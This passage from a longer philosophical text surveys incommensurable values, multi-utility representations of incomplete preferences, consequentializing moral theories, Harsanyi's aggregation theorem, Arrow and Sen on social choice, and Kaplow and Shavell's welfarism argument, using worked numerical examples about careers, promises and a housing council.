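Dorr and colleagues draw part of their evidence from how people reason. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's", almost anyone would infer that Kyle's paper is better. If the papers were incommensurable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. An opponent might say that people are generalising from easy cases, in which the inference works. Dorr and colleagues reply that many generalisations hold in most cases without seeming logically valid. For example, most food is not pecan pie, but nobody thinks that "this is food, so it is not a pecan pie" is a valid inference.

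Another argument against incommensurability relies on the principle that a good career is better than one that is not good. Suppose two legal careers differ by ten dollars in salary, and the better-paid one just counts as good while the other just fails to. If small improvements generally leave hard comparisons unsettled, some musical career should be incommensurable with both. But if that musical career is good, it is better than the worse-paid legal career. If it is not good, the better-paid legal career is better than it. Either way, it is not incommensurable with both. A defender of incommensurability could reply that no musical career is incommensurable with two legal careers when only one of them is good. But the same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", and so many exceptions would leave little room for incommensurability.

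Dorr and colleagues suspect that the standard shifts partway through the small improvement argument. If a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be silly to object that one more term of teaching would have put one of them ahead, because the committee is speaking roughly. People who say that neither law nor music is better may also be speaking roughly, but the claim that ten dollars improves a career requires an exact standard. On this view, no single standard makes all three premises true.

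Carlson and Risberg respond to the arguments built on the principle about good careers in *In defense of value incomparability* (2025). But what full comparability implies about weights is harder to accept. Suppose law starts out no better than music, and its salary rises a cent at a time until law is clearly better. If the two are always comparable, one particular cent must make law better than music. Dorr and colleagues accept this, and say it is no more incredible than a single cent making the difference between a good career and one that is not good.

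If unlike goods can always be ranked, any finite set of careers has a complete ranking and therefore a utility function. But "better" is vague, so many different rankings fit the way people use the word, and each has its own utility function. An analyst who picked one would be making a choice that usage doesn't determine.

### Several utility functions at once

Mathematicians can represent an incomplete ranking without first completing it. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) adapts von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to people who can't compare every pair of gambles. Aumann thought completeness, the assumption that they can, was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms and hard to accept even as an ideal. Under suitable conditions, a utility function can still give a higher number to whichever gamble the person prefers. But one gamble can also have a higher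 number than another when the person has no preference between them.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of utility functions to recover information that a single function loses. They drop completeness but keep the other standard axioms, including independence and a form of continuity. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. It is better if its expected utility is also strictly higher under at least one function. If each gamble has a strictly higher expected utility than the other under some function, the person has no ranking of the two.

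Suppose someone scores careers out of ten for income and for artistic satisfaction. Law gets (8, 3), music gets (3, 8), and the improved legal career gets (8.5, 3). The person thinks income should have a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest going to artistic satisfaction, but can't narrow it further. Each weight gives a utility function. At a weight of 0.3, law's utility is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3, or 4.5.

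| Career | Income weight 0.3 | Income weight 0.5 | Income weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (8, 3) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Improved law (8.5, 3) | 4.65 | 5.75 | 6.85 |
| Music (3, 8) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Improved law scores higher than law at every weight, by half a point times the weight on income. Music scores higher than both legal careers when the weight on income is 0.3 and lower than both when it is 0.7, so the person ranks neither legal career against music. All three premises of the small improvement argument are therefore true in this case.

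A larger improvement can settle the comparison. If the law firm gave its lawyers time to play in an orchestra and raised law's artistic score from 3 to 6, law would beat music by 6.6 to 6.5 when income has a weight of 0.3, and by more at every higher weight. Better information about the weight would help too. If the person became sure that income deserved a weight of at least 0.6, even the original legal career would beat music.

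The middle column shows the problem with using a single number. Improved law is 0.25 ahead of both law and music, but only its lead over law reflects something the person believes. Its lead over music comes only from setting the weight at 0.5. Incommensurable values can still be expressed in numbers, but one number isn't enough. Here, two are enough, the scores at weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The gap between any two careers changes at a steady rate as the weight rises, so a career that is ahead at both weights is ahead everywhere in between. Law can therefore be written as (4.5, 6.5), improved law as (4.65, 6.85) and music as (6.5, 4.5). One career is better than another when neither of its numbers is lower and at least one is higher.

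The method extends beyond two criteria. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) derives a similar set for people who lack definite probabilities as well as definite values. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) shows that preferences satisfying independence can still be represented numerically, though in a more complicated way, even if they are not transitive or continuous.

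These representations still provide only a same-verdict translation. The same pairs of numbers would fit a person who thinks there is a correct weight but doesn't know it, one who thinks "better" is vague, and one who thinks the careers are on a par. Wlodek Rabinowicz counts two options as on a par when it is rational to prefer either one, so each function in the set could stand for one of the rational preferences. The limits of 0.3 and 0.7 also seem too exact. Someone who can't say whether income deserves more than half the weight is unlikely to be certain that 0.3 is acceptable and 0.29 is not.

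### What incomplete rankings cost

A person with an incomplete ranking can make a series of reasonable choices and end up worse off. Suppose the person has the improved legal career and is offered the musical one. Neither is better, so accepting seems reasonable. Later the original legal career becomes available, and since it is neither better nor worse than the musical one, accepting it seems reasonable too. The person has now exchanged the improved legal career for the original, which is worse at every weight, and might pay to get the improved one back and start again. People with cyclical preferences have a similar problem, but they prefer each swap, while this person has no preference for either of the first two and could have refused them.

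Part of the answer for careers is practical. Nobody succeeds as a lawyer or clarinettist by changing profession every year, so the reasons for choosing either career are also reasons to stay in it. Broome replies more generally that choosing music over the improved legal career is in effect also choosing it over any worse legal career, so taking the original legal career later goes against that decision. He says people may change their minds, provided they disown the earlier choice, and are in a puzzling condition only if they endorse both choices at once. He therefore accepts that a person can end up worse off than necessary without being irrational.

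Chang replies that when two options are on a par, a person's existing reasons don't settle the choice, but the person can create a new reason by committing to one of them. Someone who commits to music then has a reason to turn down the legal career when it is offered again. This account fits careers and marriages better than small choices, where people often pick something without committing to it.

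Both replies make the right choice depend on the person's past. Two people with the same options and the same incomplete ranking may have reason to choose differently because one of them turned law down last year. A numerical translation would have to include that history in its description of the options. The person could instead adopt a weight of 0.5 and stick to it. That would stop the losing series at the first step, because improved law would then beat music, but the choice would come from the weight and not from any view about the careers.

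Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raises a different problem, about gambles. Suppose someone has no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either makes no difference to that. In the version from *Hard Choices Made Harder*, a coin toss decides what is in two boxes:

| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Skiing plus $20 | Beach plus $20 |
| Right | Beach | Skiing |

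Hare argues that the person should take the left box because each box gives an even chance of either holiday and the left one adds $20 for certain. But if the coin has landed heads, the choice is between skiing plus $20 and the beach, and if it has landed tails, the choice is between the beach plus $20 and skiing. The person has no preference in either case. The person therefore knows before looking at the coin that either result would leave no reason to prefer the left box, so it is hard to explain why there should be one now. Philosophers still disagree about the case, and Bales, Cohen and Handfield, among others, reject Hare's answer.

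The axioms behind Dubra and colleagues' theorem imply that Hare is right. Skiing plus $20 is better than skiing, and the beach plus $20 is better than the beach. By independence, an even chance of the two holidays with the money is better than an even chance of the two without it, and every utility function in the set gives the left box the higher expected utility. Someone who sees no reason to prefer the left box must therefore reject one of the axioms, perhaps the assumption that only the final probability of each outcome matters. That person also cares which holiday each box would contain on the same toss of the coin, which expected utilities don't capture.

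## Restating duties and rights as the value of outcomes

Someone who cares what the other box held can still have expected utilities if the analyst describes the prizes more fully. "Skiing, when the other box held the beach holiday" then counts as a separate outcome, and independence no longer requires a preference for the left box. Some philosophers apply the same method to moral theories, which is called consequentializing. They try to restate any moral theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, under a ranking of outcomes that fits the theory. If they succeed, duties and rights are less of an obstacle to a quantitative metalanguage than they seem, because a utility function can represent most rankings of outcomes.

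### The recipe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* traces the project back to Mill, who answered the charge that utilitarianism was "a doctrine worthy only of swine" by ranking intellectual pleasures above bodily ones. Mill changed what counted as a good outcome and kept the instruction to produce the best one. James Dreier described the general method in 1993, and Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that it works for any plausible theory. It has four steps:

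1. List the features that make acts right or wrong according to the theory.
2. Describe the outcome of each act as everything that would be the case if the person performed it, including the act itself. If Abe breaks a promise, the outcome includes the fact that Abe broke a promise.
3. Use the listed features to rank the outcomes, so that the outcome of a permissible act always ranks above the outcome of an impermissible alternative.
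4. Add the rule that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranking outcome.

Someone might think that lying is wrong because God forbids it. In the restated theory, lying is wrong because outcomes in which the person lies rank below outcomes in which the person obeys all the Ten Commandments. Under both theories, the same lies are wrong.

### One promise against five

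Suppose Abe, a housing officer, has promised a family a flat. Five officers in nearby towns have made similar promises, which they will break unless Abe gives them the money for the flat he promised. Many people think Abe should keep his promise anyway.

Counting broken promises as bad outcomes does not produce this verdict. If each broken promise is equally bad, five are worse than one, however bad each is. Giving promises absolute priority over money doesn't help either, because promises are broken whichever option is chosen.

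An analyst could try a ranking in which Abe's promise counts ten times as much as anyone else's. Abe would get the right instruction, but Bert might not. If Bert had to choose between the same two outcomes, he would have a duty to choose the one in which he keeps his own promise, even though Abe breaks his. The two duties require opposite orders, so no shared ranking fits both.

The usual solution, which Amartya Sen proposed in the early 1980s, is to let the ranking of outcomes depend on who ranks them. Suppose each officer subtracts ten points for breaking a promise of their own and one point for every promise someone else breaks. A bystander, who has made no promise, subtracts one point for every broken promise.

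| Who is ranking | Abe keeps his promise, five break theirs | Abe breaks his promise, five keep theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | −5 | −1 |
| Abe | −5 | −10 |
| Bert | −14 | −1 |

Abe now does best by keeping his promise, and so does Bert. But a weight of ten is too low for an absolute duty, because Abe would score better by breaking his promise if that prevented eleven others from breaking theirs. S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), describes restating an absolute ban on lying by having each person treat their own lies as infinitely bad. Finite numbers also work, as they did for the council that put rehousing households ahead of any saving. Abe can subtract 1 from his score for each promise he breaks and m/(1 + m) for m promises that others break, so no number of their broken promises lowers his score as much as one of his own.

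In a harder version, Abe made all six promises himself. If he keeps the one due today, he will have no money for the five due next year. If each broken promise subtracts ten points, keeping today's promise scores −50 and breaking it scores −10. Someone who thinks Abe must still keep today's promise needs a ranking that also depends on the time. If Abe subtracts ten points for each promise he breaks now and one for each he breaks at any other time, keeping today's promise scores −5 and breaking it scores −10. Next year, each later promise he breaks will subtract ten points and having broken the first will subtract only one, so the scores will be −50 and −1. Abe will then wish he had broken the first promise, although nothing unexpected has happened.

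According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders offer independent grounds for letting the rankings differ: people have a special responsibility for their own actions, so Abe should blame himself more for breaking one promise than for letting two other people break theirs. This is a plausible reason for Abe and Bert to rank the outcomes differently, but it is less clear why Abe's ranking should change between this year and next.

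Relative rankings also make the method less useful for public decisions. A regional board with enough money to keep either Abe's promise or the other five can't simply use Abe's scores or Bert's, because the two sets conflict. It could use the bystander's scores, but those leave out the duty that the relative rankings were supposed to capture.

### What a single ranking excludes

If the recipe works for every moral theory, calling a theory consequentialist might say nothing about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Value Pluralism* mentions this charge of triviality. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, answers it by arguing that some moral views cannot be restated. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that an act is right when, and only when, its world ranks at least as high as every available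 alternative. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: which outcomes are right to choose depends on what is available and not on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: in every situation, at least one available act is right.
- Dominance: if one outcome is right and another wrong when both are available, the second is never right when the first is available.

Abe's duty violates agent neutrality. Brown considers ranking pairs of worlds and people, so that the same world can rank differently for Abe and Bert. But many different rankings of such pairs would fit the same duties. No choice depends on whether Abe's broken promise is worse for Abe than Bert's is for Bert, because nobody chooses between being Abe and being Bert. Brown concludes that, on this approach, there is no single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximise. A defender of relative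 rankings could accept this and still regard the differences between those rankings as harmless, like the arbitrary zero point of a utility scale. Brown also admits that agent neutrality would exclude nothing if no two people could ever face a choice between exactly the same worlds.

Suppose next that Abe has promised the same flat to two families and that breaking a promise is always wrong. Whatever he does is wrong, but any ranking of finitely many outcomes without cycles has at least one outcome with nothing above it, and the act that leads to that outcome would not count as wrong. Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible anyway. Martin Peterson suggests a cyclical ranking, in which every outcome has another above it. This correctly makes every act wrong, but no utility function can represent a cycle, so it doesn't help someone who wants to translate duties into numbers.

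Dominance rules out theories that require people only to do well enough. Brown's example is a rule that permits any act producing at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best available act. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the minimum is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is not. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the minimum falls to 80, and both 100 and 80 are permissible. The option worth 80 changes from wrong to right even though the option worth 100 is available in both cases, which violates dominance.

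Theodore Sider's self-other utilitarianism fails for a similar reason. It permits an act that is best for everyone in total or best for everyone except the person acting, so people may accept a larger loss to give others a smaller benefit. For example, someone with a severe headache may give their last aspirin to a stranger with a mild headache. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a consequentialist theory with two rankings, whereas Brown allows such a theory only one. Much of the dispute about which theories the recipe covers therefore concerns how many rankings a theory may use and whether they may vary from person to person.

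Brown thinks the exclusions are good for consequentialism, because a theory that excludes nothing has no content. But they are a problem for a quantitative metalanguage, which is supposed to cover every value language, including those of people who believe in moral dilemmas or who think an act need only be good enough.

### The last apple

Dominance assumes that an outcome keeps its value when the alternatives change. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms. In Sen's best-known example (reproduced in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura, 2008), a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one.

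These choices look inconsistent. The guest prefers taking nothing to taking an apple when the basket holds one apple, but prefers taking an apple when it holds two. No utility function over "an apple" and "nothing" can fit both choices. A utility function can fit them if "taking the last apple" is a separate outcome. For example, it can assign 2 to taking an apple and leaving one, 1 to taking nothing, and 0 to taking the last apple.

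The objection is that the analyst has relied on an understanding of manners to construct the numbers. A choice of fruit has countless features, and the analyst picked out "last" because taking the last apple is rude. Counting apples won't always identify the rude choice. Bossert and Suzumura discuss a basket with one apple and one orange. Under an earlier formal model of politeness, a guest who prefers apples would take the orange, but this isn't kind if everyone else prefers oranges. An analyst with only a list of fruit can't work out what to do without asking someone who understands manners.

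Some redescriptions don't have this problem. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the house, an analyst can distinguish "tea in a house where people take cocaine" from "tea in a house where they probably don't". This distinction uses no moral words, although the person's preference between the two may still rest on a moral view.

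Bossert and Suzumura keep manners out of the ranking by listing forbidden choices separately. Each entry pairs a set of options with an item that nobody may take from it, and the guest chooses the best item that isn't forbidden. Taking the apple is forbidden when the only options are one apple and nothing, so the guest can leave it and still rank apples above nothing in every case. This describes the guest more naturally, as someone who wants the apple and thinks it would be rude to take it. But the numbers now cover only part of the guest's judgment, and the rest is in a list that someone has to write using their knowledge of manners. If the list may contain anything, this method can fit any choices, because the analyst can forbid every item the person didn't take.

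### When outcomes count as different

Redescription has the same weakness. John Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, but it disappears if staying at home instead of mountaineering counts as a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome, since only the first is cowardly.

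Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows how easily the same redescription can make bad reasoning look consistent. Herb wants only the highest return on his investment. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences don't form a cycle either. An analyst can remove any cycle this way, so unless something limits redescription, the requirement of transitivity rules out no preferences.

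As Filipović reports Broome's limit, an analyst may treat two outcomes as different if and only if the difference gives people a rational ground for preferring one. Maurice has reason to care whether staying at home is cowardly, but Herb gets the same from his Fiat shares whether or not he turned down Volkswagen. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this argument against the view, associated with David Hume, that preferences can be irrational only in combination. Someone who holds that view can't accept Broome's limit, because it requires people to be indifferent between some outcomes.

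The analyst therefore needs to know what it is rational to care about before assigning any numbers. In the guest's case, the analyst must decide whether rudeness matters. In Abe's case, the analyst must decide whether it is rational for Abe to prefer Bert breaking a promise to breaking one himself. People who believe in such duties disagree about this with people who want to minimise broken promises. Broome's rule would let the analyst distinguish the outcomes only after settling that dispute.

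Other philosophers have looked for a limit on redescription that leaves these judgments to the person choosing. Dreier would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and "home, when the alternative was Rome". Nobody could face this choice, but Maurice's answer shows whether his preferences still form a cycle after the redescription. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory already assumes a description containing everything relevant to the person, and that a separate theory should say which descriptions are legitimate. Filipović replies that Herb could give answers that pass Dreier's test, and that Herb's feelings about Volkswagen are relevant to him. Almost any preferences will count as transitive if the person's own concerns determine which outcomes are different, and the only alternative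 is a theory of what people ought to care about. Filipović would rather stop redescribing and accept that some kinds of decision don't require transitivity, but then no utility function could represent some reasonable preferences.

### Whether the reasons survive

Some philosophers want a restatement only to give the same verdicts as the original theory. Seth Lazar restates his own duty-based theory so that he can apply decision theory to it. He takes the verdicts the theory gives when all the facts are known and uses the restated version to work out what to do when some are not. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele accept that such a restatement may misrepresent why acts are right or wrong, as long as it correctly identifies which acts are right.

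For this purpose, matching the verdicts in cases of certainty isn't enough. Whether Abe gives his own promise a weight of ten or twenty, he should keep it when breaking it would prevent five others from breaking theirs. But suppose he must choose between two plans. The cautious plan carries a 5 per cent chance that he breaks his promise and makes two other officers certain to break theirs. The bold plan carries a 20 per cent chance that he breaks his own and affects nobody else. With a weight of ten, the cautious plan scores −2.5 and the bold plan −2, so he should choose the bold plan. With a weight of twenty, the scores are −3 and −4, so he should choose the cautious one. To choose between the weights, Abe has to decide how much worse it is to break his own promise, and he can't work that out from the rule that he should keep it even to prevent five others from breaking theirs.

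Dreier and Jennie Louise make the much stronger claim that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If so, the translation loses no reasons, because there was only ever one theory. But the method also works in reverse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A follower of Kant can restate utilitarianism as a theory of respect for humanity by assuming that an act shows proper respect if and only if it produces the most happiness. So being able to translate a theory into outcomes is no evidence that outcomes are more basic than respect.

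Brown compares a restated theory to a blue replica of a red house. The replica wouldn't satisfy someone who had paid a painter to turn the red house blue, because the original would still be red. Defenders of the restatement could answer this, he suggests, by defining "the good" as whatever people ought to maximise. Anyone whose theory gives the same verdicts as a ranking would then already believe in maximising the good, even if they didn't know it. But on that definition, calling an outcome best only means that people ought to bring it about, and can't explain why they ought to.

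An example from Frank Jackson casts doubt on whether ranking the outcomes even settles what someone ought to do. Wonderful things will happen if a man raises both arms, dreadful things will happen if he raises only the left, and the outcome will be acceptable if he does nothing. He could raise both, but he knows that if he raises the left he won't raise the right. Some philosophers say he ought not to raise his left arm, because dreadful things would follow. Others say he ought to, because it is part of the best thing he could do. They rank the outcomes identically but disagree about what he should do, so "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" don't seem to mean the same thing.

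Portmore wants the restatement to be a substantive moral theory, not just a notation, and to improve on both utilitarianism and its rivals. He holds that acts are right or wrong because of which outcomes people ought to prefer. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross had argued the reverse, that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong. More recently, Christopher Howard has objected using a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He thinks the reason to refuse is the value of the person you would kill, and that the restated theory replaces this reason with a self-indulgent wish not to be a killer yourself.

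Portmore can reply that the wish itself rests on the victim's value. You owe the victim respect, so you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill them, and that is why killing them is wrong. Likewise, the family's claim on Abe gives him a reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise. The family's claim is still the original ground, so this comes close to a same-reason translation. A critic will still say that the claim directly makes breaking the promise wrong, and that Abe's preference follows from that wrongness and doesn't explain it.

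The four-step recipe doesn't preserve even that much, because it copies only the verdicts. An officer who keeps promises only because God commands it would lose that reason if convinced that God had no objection to broken promises, but nothing in the ranking would show that it needed to change.

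## Putting many people's interests on one scale

Abe's ranking covered one person's preferences, but a council decides for forty households, the families on its waiting list and everyone who pays its taxes. These people want different things, and even if each had a perfect utility function, the council would have to combine the functions before it could call one plan better than another.

### Harsanyi's theorem

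In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under three conditions, the only way to combine people's utilities is to add them up. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conditions as follows:

- The ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
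- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The last condition is a version of the Pareto principle, the rule that a decision maker should never go against everyone's interests at once. This version applies to gambles as well as to outcomes that are certain. By the theorem, the overall ranking then follows a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

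Suppose the council has one large flat and two tenants, Ann and Ben. Each gets a utility of 1 from the large flat and 0 from having no flat, and the council thinks it equally good to house either. The council could also split the flat into two small ones. Each tenant finds a small flat as good as an even chance of getting the large one, so the split gives each a utility of 0.5.

1. Tossing a coin for the large flat gives each tenant an even chance of it. For both of them, the toss is exactly as good as the split, so by the Pareto condition the two are equally good overall.
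2. Giving the flat to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben. By independence, a toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either.
3. The split is therefore exactly as good as giving the whole flat to Ann.

The utilities add up to 1 in each case. The same method applies to other outcomes. If a plan gives Ann a utility of 0.7 and Ben 0.2, Ann and Ben each find it as good as a lottery with a 70 per cent chance that Ann gets the large flat, a 20 per cent chance that Ben does, and a 10 per cent chance that neither does. If the council assigns a value of 0 to housing nobody and 1 to housing either tenant, the plan has a value of 0.9. If the council instead considered housing Ann twice as valuable as housing Ben, the plan would have a value of 1.6.

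The theorem doesn't determine which of these weights is right. Ann's 1 and Ben's 1 are only the tops of their own scales, and nothing so far shows that the flat would benefit them equally. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. In another of Harsanyi's arguments, an impartial observer has an equal chance of being Ann or Ben and ranks the plans from that position. The observer supplies the missing comparison by judging how being Ann in a large flat compares with being Ben in one. John Rawls used a similar device but thought that people in this position would choose the plan whose worst-off person does best.

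Many people would also dispute the example's conclusion, whatever the weights. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin seems better than handing the flat to Ann, because the toss gives Ben a fair chance. The council could try treating "Ann gets the flat after a fair toss" as a separate outcome. But the Pareto condition requires the council to ignore how it chose if the method makes neither tenant better or worse off, so fairness can count only if unfair treatment is itself bad for Ben. Someone who prefers the split to the toss, because the toss is certain to leave one tenant with nothing, must also reject one of the conditions, most likely the Pareto condition for gambles. The toss and the split are equally good for each tenant in advance and differ only in how equal the results will be.

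### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even if all three conditions are true. Utilitarians want to add up amounts of welfare, but the utilities in the theorem represent a ranking of gambles. The theorem doesn't show that a difference in utility measures a difference in welfare.

Suppose someone could measure welfare directly and found that each tenant's utility was the square root of their welfare. Ann would then rather have 36 units of welfare for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing, because the utility of 36 is 6 and the gamble's expected utility is 5. The council must choose between a plan that gives Ann 100 units and Ben none and a plan that gives them 36 each. The unequal plan produces more welfare, 100 units against 72, but the equal plan produces more utility, 12 against 10. With equal weights, Harsanyi's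 formula ranks the equal plan higher, whereas Bentham would have chosen the unequal one. The formula would then fit utilitarianism less well than it fits prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

Harsanyi replied that Sen was willing to use the formula but not to call the numbers welfare, and described this as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". As Greaves says, this reply misses the point, because Sen was asking whether the numbers are welfare.

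Greaves offers Harsanyi a better answer. Before decision theory, people who talked about well-being had no settled way to say how much larger one gain was than another, so there was no exact quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong. Greaves compares this to asking whether a cubic package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does only if "twice as big" refers to the length of a side rather than to volume. People can agree about which packages are bigger without having settled what "twice as big" means, and someone who decides to use it for length makes the phrase more exact without misusing it. On this account, Harsanyi did the same for "well-being" and then proved that, in the more exact sense, overall good is a weighted sum of it.

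A critic could answer by proposing a rival scale. Greaves considers counting the distinct levels of happiness between two states, or measuring whatever in the brain turns out to produce happiness, such as the concentration of a hormone. There is little reason to think either scale measures how much a gain matters. Two states of bliss might be separated by a great many levels even though nobody would think the difference between them important. Utilities based on gambles at least reflect which losses are worth risking for which gains.

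This answers the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject, but it also changes what kind of translation the theorem provides. If earlier talk of welfare was too vague to settle which of the council's two plans produces more, the sum must be giving people a new, exact term rather than restating what they already meant. Someone who had always thought that the step from 36 to 100 was clearly larger than the step from 0 to 36 would have to give up that judgment or use another word for it.

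### What the council is allowed to know

Many economists of Harsanyi's time thought there was no scientific basis for comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, and worked with rankings alone. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 how little a council can do with those. The encyclopedia entry *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)* lists four conditions that a rule for combining rankings might be expected to meet:

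- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nondictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule that produces a complete and transitive social ranking meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. It would do so if three tenants ranked building sites A, B and C in the orders given earlier for cost, speed and closeness. Giving each site two points for every first place and one for every second place avoids cycles, but moving C up or down somebody's list can then change whether A beats B.

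Sen traced the problem to how little information Arrow's framework lets the rule use. Suppose plan P gives Ann 9 units of welfare and Ben 2, while plan Q gives Ann 5 and Ben 4. A council given only the rankings knows that Ann prefers P and Ben prefers Q. If it can also compare levels of welfare, it can see that Ben is worse off under either plan, and a council that puts the worst off first will choose Q. If it can compare gains and losses, it can see that choosing P over Q gives Ann 4 more units and Ben 2 fewer, and a utilitarian council will choose P. With rankings alone, the council can't state either principle, so it can't choose between them. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's 1998 award, refusing to compare people's welfare avoided a hard question but made it impossible to say anything worthwhile about inequality.

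Some judgments about distribution can't be expressed even when people's welfare can be compared. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even a council that can compare both levels and differences of welfare must use rules that ignore a range of distributional issues. For example, if the zero point of the welfare scale is arbitrary, as it was for the officer's utilities, the council can't object that plan P gives Ann more than four times as much welfare as Ben.

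Even complete information about people's welfare would leave out some of what value judgments depend on. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Howard Chang, 2000) describes Sen's comparison of two societies, each with the same two people. In one, the government has taxed the richer person to help the poorer. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. Welfarism judges societies only by how well off people are, so if each person is as well off in one society as in the other, it must rank the two equally. Torture usually does enormous harm, so equal welfare is unlikely. But someone who thinks the torture is worse even when welfare is equal can't express that judgment in terms of welfare alone.

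### Kaplow and Shavell's proof

In 2001 Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell defended welfarism by arguing that anyone who gives independent weight to something besides welfare will sometimes have to choose an option that everyone likes less than another. Their proof, as they restate it in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2004), covers methods that assign a number to every complete description of the world. It assumes that there is some good everyone wants more of, and that a small enough change in the amount of that good changes the number only slightly.

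1. If the method doesn't depend only on people's utilities, there must be two states in which everyone has the same utility but which get different numbers. Suppose the state with the higher number is fairer.
2. Give everyone a little more of the good in the less fair state. Everyone now prefers that state to the fairer one.
3. If the addition is small enough, the less fair state still has the lower number, so the method picks the state that nobody prefers.

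The proof applies to the analyst who entered the council's broken promise as a cost of £2 million, whether or not anybody heard of it. That entry brought the analyst closest to the tenant's own reasons, but it can make the method reject a plan that everyone in the town prefers. Suppose the town has 100,000 residents, and the council can either keep its promise or break it and pay compensation that leaves everyone exactly as well off as if it had kept it, even after counting any distress the tenants feel about the breach. The method favours keeping the promise by £2 million. Now suppose that breaking it would also free enough money to give every resident another £1. That adds only £100,000, so the method still favours keeping the promise, although every resident, tenants included, would rather have the other plan. The same is true of any payment below £20.

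Kaplow and Shavell conclude that people who accept the Pareto principle should give fairness no independent weight. They ask what purpose a fairness principle serves if following it makes everyone worse off, including the people it was meant to protect. That is hard to answer for anyone who wants wrongdoers punished even when neither the victims nor anyone else would benefit. But the proof shows only that the Pareto principle conflicts with giving fairness independent weight. Someone who is surer that promises matter than that unanimous preferences must always prevail can use the same proof to reject the Pareto principle.

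Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same main title, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, accept the result for a single society with one set of preferences. They object that welfarism, as social choice theorists use the word, also requires the same formula for combining utilities in every society. Suppose Ann ran the tenants' association in one town for years, Ben did the same in another, and each town's council gives that person's utility double weight. The two towns could then rank the same plans differently even if their utilities were identical. Within each town, the ranking depends only on utilities and never goes against a unanimous preference, so the proof doesn't rule it out. But both councils are responding to something besides welfare. Ruling out such weighting requires further assumptions, including transitivity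 and an independence condition.

Kaplow and Shavell agree, but reply that the point doesn't help the principles they had in mind. People who think the punishment should fit the crime mean that, within one society, a system where it does is better than one where it doesn't, even if everyone is equally well off under both. The case of the council partly supports each side. The council's promise to forty households is a fact about the town whatever the council does next, so the council could give those households' losses double weight because of it. But it would then see nothing wrong with breaking the promise if the compensation was high enough, whereas the tenant objected to the breach itself.

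Howard Chang argues that a theory of fairness can include the Pareto principle and give it priority, so that the council does what is fairest unless everyone prefers something else. Kaplow and Shavell object that the tiniest saving in administrative costs could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replies in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) that this happens only when everybody is willing to give up their claim to fair treatment. If the saving leaves even one person worse off, the council still does what is fairest.

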